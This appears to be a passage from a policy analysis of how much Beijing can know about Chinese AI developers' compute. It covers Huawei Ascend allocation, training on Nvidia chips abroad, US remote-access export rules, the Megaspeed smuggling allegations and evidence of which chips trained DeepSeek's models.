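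Shortages also make resale more profitable. Zhou Zhifeng, a partner at the investment firm Qiming Venture Partners, told 杨 that speculation had driven the price of some servers from 3 million yuan to more than 10 million. A customer with a large allocation could earn a lot by selling part of it to a developer that Huawei had turned away, or could rent out the machines without moving them. Huawei might notice a missing supernode, but would be less likely to notice another company running jobs on one. Officials would need the cloud companies' billing records to detect that.

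Investors expect the shortage to ease. Some predict that Huawei's monthly capacity for the Ascend 950 and 960, now in the tens of thousands, could pass 100,000 and perhaps reach several times that, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026). These predictions were raising share prices at the time, and Epoch AI's figures for memory suggest they may be too optimistic. But Huawei is building its own factories, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* suggests that together they could eventually make more than SMIC, which would free SMIC's capacity for Cambricon and others. Buyers would then have more suppliers, and the government would have to coordinate several sellers to keep chips from one developer.

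The most serious weakness is that many developers don't use Ascend chips for training. Tang wanted domestic chips used for inference, and so did officials when they agreed to let in some H200s for training. The 950PR makes up more than 40 percent of Huawei's new compute in 2026, and Huawei designed it for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. Withholding the 950PR from a developer that trains on Nvidia chips would slow its chatbot before it slowed work on its next model. The developer might have to move some Nvidia chips from training to inference to keep its customers, but it could choose to serve fewer customers instead.

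Deciding who gets Ascend chips would give Beijing more power if developers also trained models on them. Since the US restricted remote access to advanced chips in November, leading Chinese developers have indicated they will adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster, according to a brokerage report cited by Yicai Global. The same report describes training advanced models on Chinese chips as a major challenge. Beijing's control over training through Huawei's chip orders will therefore depend partly on whether the Ascend 960 and its software are good enough to replace Nvidia's.

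## Chinese firms training abroad and the reach of Chinese law

A Chinese developer that doesn't want to train on Ascend chips can use Nvidia chips abroad. These chips never pass through Chinese customs or appear in Huawei's sales records, and no Chinese county approves the buildings that house them.

Several people in the data centre industry told the Chinese business magazine Caijing that many AI companies now train their models in foreign data centres and run inference, which is less demanding and can manage with weaker chips, in China (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, 2026).

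### Renting, leasing and owning

Chinese companies get machines abroad in three main ways, and each leaves different papers at the company's offices in China.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | What the mainland offices might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Renting machines from a foreign cloud company | The cloud company | A rental contract, bills and job logs |
| Leasing a whole data centre from a partner | The partner or the tenant | A long lease, and perhaps the chip orders |
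| Building one through a foreign subsidiary | The subsidiary | Accounts, loan papers and perhaps an investment filing |

Leasing data-centre space is the usual model in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, finds that landlords own 84 percent of the region's data centres. The two largest China-linked landlords, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35 percent of the ten biggest operators' capacity, and their main tie to China is ByteDance. ByteDance also has data centres in Finland.

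Nobody publishes a count of the data centres' tenants. Garcia Herrero estimates from known owners and tenants that 32 percent of the live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 percent. These figures cover data centres of all kinds, so they can't be converted directly into numbers of AI chips.

ChinaTalk's median estimate of 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad was about 37 percent of the compute available to Chinese companies. Garcia Herrero cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which puts compute rented abroad at 23 percent of China's total in 2026 and 32 percent by 2027. Twenty-three percent of ChinaTalk's total would be about 640,000 H100-equivalents, near the bottom of ChinaTalk's range. The estimates may differ partly because ChinaTalk's isn't limited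 to rented machines. Even that lower amount would be equivalent to 32 clusters of 20,000 H100s.

At least one leading Chinese model may have been trained on such a cluster. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI had used Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to train its models. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. In the reply Caijing quotes, China's foreign ministry praised the country's self-reliance and objected to politicising technology, but didn't address where Moonshot had trained its models.

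### Why US rules allowed remote use

Until November 2026, US export rules mainly covered chips as physical goods. A Malaysian data centre could lawfully buy Nvidia chips and keep them in Malaysia, and a Chinese customer could use them over the internet. According to Caijing, however, a company under US sanctions or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, needed permission to rent controlled chips, and it was illegal to deceive the provider about who the customer was or to ship the chips on to China.

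The House of Representatives had already voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill meant to close this gap by treating remote access like an export, and the bill went to the Senate. In August, after Kratsios's accusation, foreign media reported that BIS had begun checking how Chinese AI companies used Nvidia chips through third parties abroad.

Nvidia reportedly acted before BIS changed the rules. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia now requires operators to do at least 51 percent of their business with non-Chinese customers. *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the limit as a share of revenue. Nvidia's sales staff told operators about the policy, apparently without putting it in any official document.

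Such a rule limits an operator's dependence on Chinese customers more than it limits the compute those customers can use. An operator that rents out 100,000 chips, all at the same price, could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies. But to comply, the operator has to know which of its customers are Chinese, and Nvidia has a reason to ask it for that information.

Chinese companies expected tighter rules. On 12 November three people told Reuters that companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad, according to The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026). A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in capacity, some companies had contacted data centre operators, and smaller AI developers were considering doing the same. The article mentions no signed contracts or quantities.

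Three days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Besides the licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient has an American parent. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. They must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

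Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts linked data centres together, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by spreading its work over several connected buildings. The law firm also thinks that some of what BIS now says about the legality of earlier remote access is open to challenge. Operators who thought they had followed the old rules may therefore be reluctant to discuss their past Chinese customers.

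Commercial recommender systems, which choose videos or products for users, are exempt. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest, and the same chips could train a language model at night. An operator would have to inspect the jobs running on the chips, or take ByteDance's word, to know which it was doing.

By 1 December Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. If Chinese developers lose their foreign machines, some training will probably return to the mainland, where Chinese officials can inspect it. Developers that stay abroad without a licence would have to hide behind other companies, which would make their compute harder for either government to find.

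### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that rents machines to Chinese customers, imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, according to C4ADS. Bloomberg and The New York Times describe it as Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware. C4ADS also traced a network of owners behind the company who may have ties to China.

According to press accounts, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000. The first number fits the import value of $4.6 billion, which works out to about $34,000 per chip, a plausible price for chips that arrive in complete servers. The difference between the two numbers is 50,000, which is also the most that Epoch AI assumed Megaspeed had diverted to China.

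Those 50,000 chips may not have gone to China. Some could have been in storage, on their way to a data centre, or at sites that Nvidia hadn't yet checked. In an interview on 29 October 2026, Jensen Huang said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one", according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). A count of deployed chips wouldn't include any that Megaspeed had bought but never installed.

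The Financial Times, however, reported that customers in China who wanted restricted chips decided an offshore shell company would help them get around the controls. Megaspeed, then run by Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen, passed Nvidia's checks in 2023 and became one of its largest customers in the region. A network of companies linked to her then allegedly helped smuggle chips into China. *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026), which summarises the reporting, adds that nobody outside the investigation knows exactly how the chips travelled or how many there were.

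American officials have investigated Megaspeed since 2024. In a joint statement in November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list the next month. In June 2025, BIS and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department has since taken over a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges and gave no number or value for the chips (黃, 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*).

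On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding seven companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed and several affiliates. The rule refers to a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diverting chips, but doesn't state that any diversion took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Chinese officials who wanted to know what Apex does could ask Alibaba's managers in Hangzhou.

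Megaspeed denies breaking any law. It says Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025 and no longer has a role there, and it has hired outside lawyers to investigate, as PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) also reports. Singapore's police found no offence but gave her a warning and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The police are continuing their inquiries. No court has found that Megaspeed or Alice Huang diverted chips.

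### The espionage allegation

On 29 October 2026, The New York Times reported that American officials had concluded Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. According to *'Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot'* (2026), they believed she had sent information to Beijing and developed a close relationship with Jensen Huang. He later admitted to an affair with her, resigned on 12 November and returned to his job eleven days later.

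Further reports in November named the Ministry of State Security. According to *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026), American intelligence officials believed the ministry had recruited her to gather information, but nobody has publicly proved this. The New York Times later reported that she had been in contact with an official linked to the ministry from 2025 until late 2026. By mid-November, the Justice Department had not determined whether she was a Chinese agent. Beijing calls the allegation a smear. One source told reporters that she was living in Beijing with the knowledge of security officials, according to The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026), but security officials could also know the whereabouts of many people who are not spies.

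If the allegation is true, a Chinese security agency had access to Megaspeed's chief executive, who would have known roughly how many chips the company had outside China, where they were and which Chinese companies rented them. If the smuggling allegations are also true, she might have known who received the smuggled chips in China.

The ministry may not have asked her about any of this. The published accounts focus on her access to Jensen Huang, who had influence in Washington over the export rules, and none reports that she supplied a list of chips or customers. The alleged contact began in 2025 and she left Megaspeed that August, so it overlapped with her time there by eight months at most. Anything she knew about the company's machines would soon have been out of date.

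Megaspeed is also only part of the market. Epoch AI's figures for the apparently missing chips work out to about 2.2 H100-equivalents each. If the 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued are similar, they total about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Even if Chinese customers rented all of them, that would be just under a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the compute Chinese companies use abroad.

The ministry might also not have shared what it learned with MIIT. Even if the allegation is entirely accurate, it is therefore weak evidence that the officials who count China's compute know about Megaspeed's chips. Those officials have a simpler source in the Chinese customers, who know what they rent.

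### What Chinese law can require

Chinese law gives officials several ways to learn about a foreign cluster, most of which depend on money, data or technology leaving the mainland.

Investment abroad is the most useful of these. Under rules that the NDRC issued in 2017, mainland companies must file their foreign investments and need approval for sensitive ones. Filings for projects worth $300 million or more go to the NDRC in Beijing, and those for smaller projects by local companies go to provincial officials. Chinese buyers paid $27,000 for an H200. At that price, a cluster of 20,000 would cost $540 million, not counting the building, so a mainland company that built one in Malaysia would have to file with the NDRC in Beijing.

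However, many Chinese internet groups have a parent company in the Cayman Islands. The rules cover some investments by offshore companies that mainland firms or residents control, but a Singaporean affiliate spending money it earned abroad may have no mainland investor above it to make the filing. Renting machines isn't normally an investment. If a mainland company pays the rent, it has to file with the tax authorities for service payments above $50,000, and its bank can ask for the contract. These records would include the price and the provider's name, but not necessarily the number of chips. If the Singaporean affiliate pays, there may be no record in China.

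Bank loans may leave better records. According to Garcia Herrero, fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion, or 64 percent, of a syndicated loan to ByteDance that was reportedly for data centres in Southeast Asia. The state owns or controls China's largest banks. Banks lending this much normally ask what they are financing, so some of them probably have construction plans and cost estimates for ByteDance's foreign sites. Officials could request these documents from the banks instead of inspecting sites in Malaysia.

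Data rules cover less of what a developer does. Since March 2024, companies have needed a CAC security assessment to send abroad "important data" or the personal information of more than a million people. A company training on public web pages could argue that its data contain neither. It can also avoid sending the data over the internet. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data, for use on about 300 rented servers. At eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 chips, far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. If they were H100s, though, they would exceed the new American threshold more than three times over.

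Beijing also controls exports of certain technologies. It added recommendation algorithms to its control list in 2020, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. These controls work best when a Chinese company sells or licenses something to a foreigner. A developer that copies its own training code onto a rented machine abroad can claim it hasn't transferred the code to anyone.

Other Chinese laws also apply abroad. The Data Security Law lets the authorities pursue people abroad whose handling of data harms China's national security, and the National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. Officials could cite the intelligence law to demand details of a foreign cluster from the company that uses it. Neither law requires companies to report regularly on the chips they use abroad or limits how much training they do on them.

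Beijing doesn't appear to have publicly ordered any company to stop training abroad, or to have demanded regular reports about it. In 2026 regulators told ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland. When Washington moved to restrict remote access, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Beijing's known actions suggest that it wants its companies to keep their foreign machines, so it has little reason to make them harder to use.

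### The Manus precedent

Beijing has been much tougher about Chinese AI companies leaving China permanently. Manus, which makes an AI agent, started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for a reported $2 billion or more. In January 2026, China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology exports and foreign investment.

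Two months later the Financial Times reported that China had stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. In April the NDRC prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it. Beijing still had power over Manus after its move to Singapore because it could act against the people who ran the company.

The same pressure would work at least as well on a company that trains models abroad but is headquartered in China. Its founders, engineers and most of its customers are in China, and it needs officials' goodwill for chips and model filings. ByteDance, for example, would find it hard to ignore an order from Beijing to stop using a cluster in Malaysia.

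Chinese officials can't order a developer to cancel a contract for a cluster abroad unless they know the contract exists. Meta announced the Manus deal publicly, so officials had a named buyer, a date and a transaction to investigate. A developer that rents another 10,000 chips in Thailand makes no such announcement.

### Who can enter the building

If Chinese officials know about a foreign site, they could learn a lot about it from the developer's offices in China. The developer has to assign jobs to the chips, so it should have logs of how many it used and for how long. Beijing could order it to submit those logs, or to connect the chips' monitoring software to a regulator's system. Officials could then measure the use of a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, much as they could for one in the Chinese province of Guizhou.

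Chinese inspectors have no authority in Malaysia. Without its permission, they couldn't count the chips in the Johor building or look for a second hall that the company had left out of its report. American officials also lack authority abroad, but in June 2025 Singapore helped them inspect Megaspeed. American officials can also threaten to cut off a data centre's supply of chips, which Beijing cannot do with Nvidia's products.

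A host government can use its own laws to enter a data center, but only on its own territory. Asked about the Megaspeed chips sent on from Singapore to other countries, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that "obviously we cannot investigate all that's happening in these countries". Nvidia can make inspections a condition of future sales in any of these countries, and it knows how many chips it sold to each customer. But if a Chinese developer has rented the chips through a shell company, neither the host government nor Nvidia necessarily knows whose jobs they are running.

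In that case the developer's managers in China might be the only people who know both where the machines are and what they are doing. Beijing could order those managers to end a training run, but it would have to take their word that they had, unless the landlord or the Malaysian authorities agreed to check.

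## The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. Outsiders have argued since then about which chips trained the company's models, though its managers presumably know. The case is a good test of what Beijing knows, because Chinese leaders have paid close attention to DeepSeek and American officials say it used chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China.

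High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI for trading, bought 10,000 Nvidia A100s in 2021, before the US restricted them, and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a cluster with the same number of A100s. High-Flyer and DeepSeek still share chips, so an official who searched a register only for DeepSeek's name could miss some of the hardware DeepSeek uses.

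### What DeepSeek has published

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the hardware used to train V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and test runs.

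The numbers are consistent with one another. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the rule of thumb for training compute applies to the smaller number:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The main training stage took about a thirtieth of 10^26 operations. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that works out to about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip, or 35 percent of the H800's rated 16-bit speed. DeepSeek could have achieved that without any hidden chips.

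*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 took 147,000 chip-hours to develop, including the preparation of training data. That is about 5 percent of V3's total. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train a preliminary version and about 80 hours to train R1 itself. The paper also says the team first tried its methods on a smaller model using A100s, so DeepSeek had more than those 512 chips.

### Chips used and chips held

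Much of the early argument came from comparing the chips in one training run with all the chips the company could use. Patel and colleagues, who work for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation. They put about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s in that total and mentioned orders for many more H20s. If H20s made up the rest, the holdings would have looked like this:

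| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents | Could Nvidia ever legally sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, bought by High-Flyer | 10,000 | 3,200 | Yes, until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | No |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Yes, until April 2025, and again from July |

Alexandr Wang, then the head of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Heise's *DeepSeek* suggests that this was a misunderstanding and that the 50,000 included all three Hopper models. The Hopper chips in the table have only about half the computing power of 50,000 H100s, and only the 10,000 H100s among them would need explaining under US export rules. The estimate covers chips DeepSeek had access to, so the company might have rented the H100s abroad.

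DeepSeek could therefore have trained V3 on 2,048 chips, as it reported, while having tens of thousands of others. Patel and colleagues point out that AI developers generally have many more chips than they use for one training run, because they also need chips for research and for serving customers. DeepSeek boasted in job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of chips, which supports a large total but not the breakdown by chip model. Patel and colleagues say they believe that breakdown, but they have not published sales records for it.

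An official who read only DeepSeek's papers would have known how large the V3 training run was but underestimated the company's capacity for a larger one.

### The Blackwell allegation

The dispute later shifted to Blackwells, the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper. The US has never allowed Nvidia to ship Blackwells to China. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had smuggled chips into China to train its next model. On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwells, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the Chinese government's hub regions for computing, but wouldn't say how the US knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips.

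DeepSeek released the model, V4, that April. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the model's parameters and training data in detail, but its description of the training set-up doesn't name the chips or give their number. The larger version, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. If DeepSeek really had 10,000 H800s and they ran as fast as they did for V3, they could have trained V4-Pro in about a month. V4's size is therefore no evidence that DeepSeek needed smuggled chips.

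The best public evidence of which chips DeepSeek used is in its models' weights. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, which the chips generate from a starting value called a seed. Their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and traces of it survive in the finished weights. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced these traces. V3 matched a Hopper chip, as DeepSeek had reported. The smaller V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, all Blackwell chips.

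The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. A search of that size should produce a match of about 8 standard deviations by chance. The strongest evidence for each model attributed to Blackwell chips was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations. For V4-Flash, Unemployment Labs also reproduced the pattern on a real Blackwell chip and ruled out the one alternative it had identified, a specially configured AMD chip. It considers that alternative very unlikely for V4-Pro.

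The pattern identifies the chips that generated the initial numbers. DeepSeek could in theory have done the training on others, but a developer would normally do both on the same cluster. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), published soon after the release, now looks wrong in describing the company as stuck on old Hopper chips. The American official had also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of the chips it used, but this pattern remained.

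The weights of DeepSeek's model do not show where the chips were, and the claim that they were in China still depends on an unnamed official and press reports. If they were in Inner Mongolia, someone broke US export rules to get them there, and a Chinese inspector could have counted them on site. If DeepSeek rented them in Malaysia, the arrangement may have been legal at the time, and Beijing would have had to rely on the company's records.

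Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, with a range of 750 to 6,000. The same calculation for V3 gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. A cluster of 2,500 Blackwells would draw about 4.4 megawatts before cooling, less than half the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. In Inner Mongolia, a county or prefecture could have reviewed a site of that size without involving the regional government.

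### The attempt to train on Ascend

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to adopt Huawei's Ascend chips after R1's success. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Ascend but ran into persistent technical problems, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference.

The Chinese news site 36Kr, as translated by ChinaTalk, gives a similar account. Its sources attributed V4's delay partly to moving the training software from Nvidia to Ascend, and described a serious training failure in mid-2025. They also mentioned internal disagreements about the direction of training, so the chips may not have been the only cause. In ChinaTalk's view, DeepSeek was under more pressure than other developers to prove that Chinese chips were good enough. The accounts mention encouragement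 and expectations, but no written order has become public.

Officials probably learned something about DeepSeek's hardware from the episode. Huawei's engineers must have known how many Ascend chips the failed run used, and the officials who had asked for the switch would have wanted to know why the run failed. They would then have learned that DeepSeek was training on Nvidia chips again, though not necessarily which chip model or how many.

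DeepSeek has since used Ascend chips much more, but mostly for inference. When it released V4, it said a shortage of high-end compute limited V4-Pro's capacity, and it expected prices to fall once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 supernodes. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from its main body of data. Because a Huawei-led team did this work, it reveals little about the chips DeepSeek uses. Post-training can also be a tiny part of total training compute, as it was for V3, where it took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports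 that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a Chinese press report relayed by TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, Li (2026) identifies the Ascend 950 as the main chip. DeepSeek also released Ascend versions of much of its software in September 2026. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027, partly because it can't buy the compute it needs elsewhere. If they are right, Huawei will be able to tell Beijing most of what it wants to know about DeepSeek's newer chips.

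### How the state has treated DeepSeek

Chinese leaders showed early support for DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day the company released R1, and met Xi with other entrepreneurs four weeks later. In March Lou Qinjian, a spokesman for China's legislature, praised DeepSeek at a press conference. The Information reported the same month that High-Flyer was holding some DeepSeek employees' passports, which kept them from travelling abroad freely. Holding the passports may have protected what the employees knew, but it would not have shown officials how many chips the company had.

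The response to the Blackwell allegation was much less specific. China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that Beijing opposed "expansive use of export controls" and the politicisation of technology. In the remarks Reuters quoted, the embassy neither confirmed nor denied that DeepSeek had the chips. China's foreign ministry responded similarly to the later allegation about Moonshot.

No published account of the Blackwell allegation mentions a Chinese inspection, audit or penalty. In July 2026, five months after the American official's statement, Chinese officials still included DeepSeek among the companies that could apply to buy H200s.

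Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* quotes an analyst who thought the Chinese government was also involved in DeepSeek's refusal to give Nvidia and AMD early access to its new model. Reuters couldn't establish the reason for the refusal, and DeepSeek may simply have wanted to give Huawei a head start.

### What Beijing could have learned

Officials had several ways to find out about DeepSeek's chips, and each had a gap.

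| Source | What it could show about DeepSeek | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Customs declarations | Who imported its older Nvidia chips | Chips imported by traders or falsely declared |
| The 2025 compute survey | How many chips it had that April, and the share made in China | Blackwells that arrived later |
| Energy reviews | The size and location of its data centres | The model and number of chips |
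| Cloud companies' bills | Any chips it rented in China | Its own data centres, which it mostly relies on |
| Model filings | Perhaps a model's size and training data | The chips that trained it |
| Huawei's sales records | Its Ascend chips | Its Nvidia chips |
| Its request for H200s | How many more chips it wanted, and why | What it already had, unless officials asked |

Senior officials almost certainly knew that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips, since its own papers described them. They probably also had some idea of which chips it used after the Ascend run failed. From 23 February 2026 they knew which company Washington suspected of having Blackwells, and in which region. The energy regulators there should have had the site's address, so officials could have checked within days whether the suspicion was correct if they had wanted to.

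It is much less certain that anyone in the government knows how many chips DeepSeek has. No public document shows that MIIT, the NDRC or any other ministry has a count. Li Qiang and Xi could praise the company without one, and officials who encouraged it to use Ascend needed to know how the run was going more than what old hardware it had.

Serial numbers would be the best evidence of whether the Blackwells were in China, because investigators could trace them as Bloomberg traced the Shanghai rack described by The Business Times. Nvidia may also have useful records of the older chips. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that the chairman of a US House committee wrote in January 2026 that Nvidia's own documents showed it had given DeepSeek extensive technical help. Engineers who give that kind of help usually need to know which chips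 their customer is using.

The second would show what Chinese officials had on file, such as DeepSeek's survey answers, an equipment list for the Inner Mongolia site, or an H200 request that included its existing chips. A list of Blackwells dated before the American official spoke would be especially valuable, because it would show that Beijing had learned of the chips on its own.

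## Why Beijing may prefer not to record smuggled chips

Officials could have checked whether DeepSeek had Blackwells in Inner Mongolia, and no published account says that they did. One possible explanation is that parts of the Chinese government would rather have no written record of smuggled chips. The argument goes like this:

1. Smuggled chips help China develop AI.
2. A written register of the chips could leak, and Washington could then impose sanctions on the buyers.
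3. Officials who record a problem become responsible for dealing with it.
4. Government agencies therefore gain by not asking.

The idea that Beijing may prefer not to record smuggled chips is an inference from incentives, and no published statement by a Chinese official describes such a policy. Officials' public answers are evasive. On 9 November 2026 a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China's position on American chips was consistent and suggested asking the competent authorities, as 孟 (2026) reported in *外媒称60万块英伟达高级芯片即将被送往中国大陆，外交部回应*. On 17 November the ministry again said its position was consistent when asked about an American investigation of a Singapore-based company, according to China Radio International's Korean service.

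Between those two dates, a reporter asked about H200s at a Chinese university. The spokesperson Mao Ning replied, "I am not aware of the specific situation you mentioned," according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). The university had posted the purchase on its own website three weeks earlier. Diplomats often avoid awkward questions, though, so these answers are weak evidence of what the planning ministries know.

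### Testing the argument

Smuggled chips add to China's compute, and some people who carry them believe they are serving the country. A student who took six Nvidia chips through Singapore customs for $600 said, "I'm glad I was able to do something for my country," according to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market*.

But Beijing has often put other aims ahead of getting more compute. The 600,000 H200s it has left in Hong Kong have almost as much computing power as all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. In January, officials asked companies to halt H200 orders to keep them from stockpiling American chips before the government had decided what to allow, according to *China Asks Tech Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia H200 AI Chips* (Sriram, 2026). Port inspections of arriving shipments eventually covered smuggled chips too, but no published account describes officials searching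 a data centre for them. All this is consistent with a government that wants fewer new foreign chips but sees no reason to switch off the ones already running.

The fear of leaks has some basis. Invoices from China's tax administration show that the server company Sharetronic sold 276 Supermicro servers and 32 Dell servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million in May and June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. The Supermicro model holds H100s or H200s. Sharetronic had given redacted invoices to a credit agency when it offered servers as collateral, but Bloomberg saw two that named the models. Sharetronic says its equipment came from legal channels. Its share price fell by the daily limit of 20 percent after US authorities arrested Supermicro's co-founder.

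Chinese officials also take the threat of sanctions seriously. In July 2026, after American officials talked about punishing Chinese AI companies for copying US models, the Commerce Ministry objected to sanctions on "groundless pretexts" (MOFCOM 2026, translated).

However, the tax authorities already had Sharetronic's invoices, so the state had a record of those servers even without a register. Public universities even publish their purchases. In *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, Baptista (2026) reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found several institutions buying or renting restricted chips. Shenzhen University, for example, paid 769,800 yuan for three H100s in September.

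The state can also keep a purchase secret. Official procurement data conceal some buyers' names, which generally means that the buyer is a sensitive state-controlled organisation, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*. Companies were also not allowed to disclose data from the 2025 compute survey. A leaked national list would do more damage than a few leaked invoices, but that risk is a better reason to guard the list than to avoid keeping one.

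The claim about responsibility is plausible in any bureaucracy, but it requires a problem that somebody would have to solve, and owning a smuggled chip does not seem to be one under Chinese law. C4ADS found that MIIT's own research institute bought its A100s under a public contract with a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked conglomerate. Whoever signed the contract evidently did not expect trouble. Officials running the survey also had some protection, because the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization made companies primarily responsible for their own answers.

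Officials have more reason to avoid recording smuggled chips when Beijing has given them an order to enforce. An official who records Nvidia chips in a new state-funded data centre has to enforce the ban on them, and one who finds a server that entered China as "toys" may have to tell customs.

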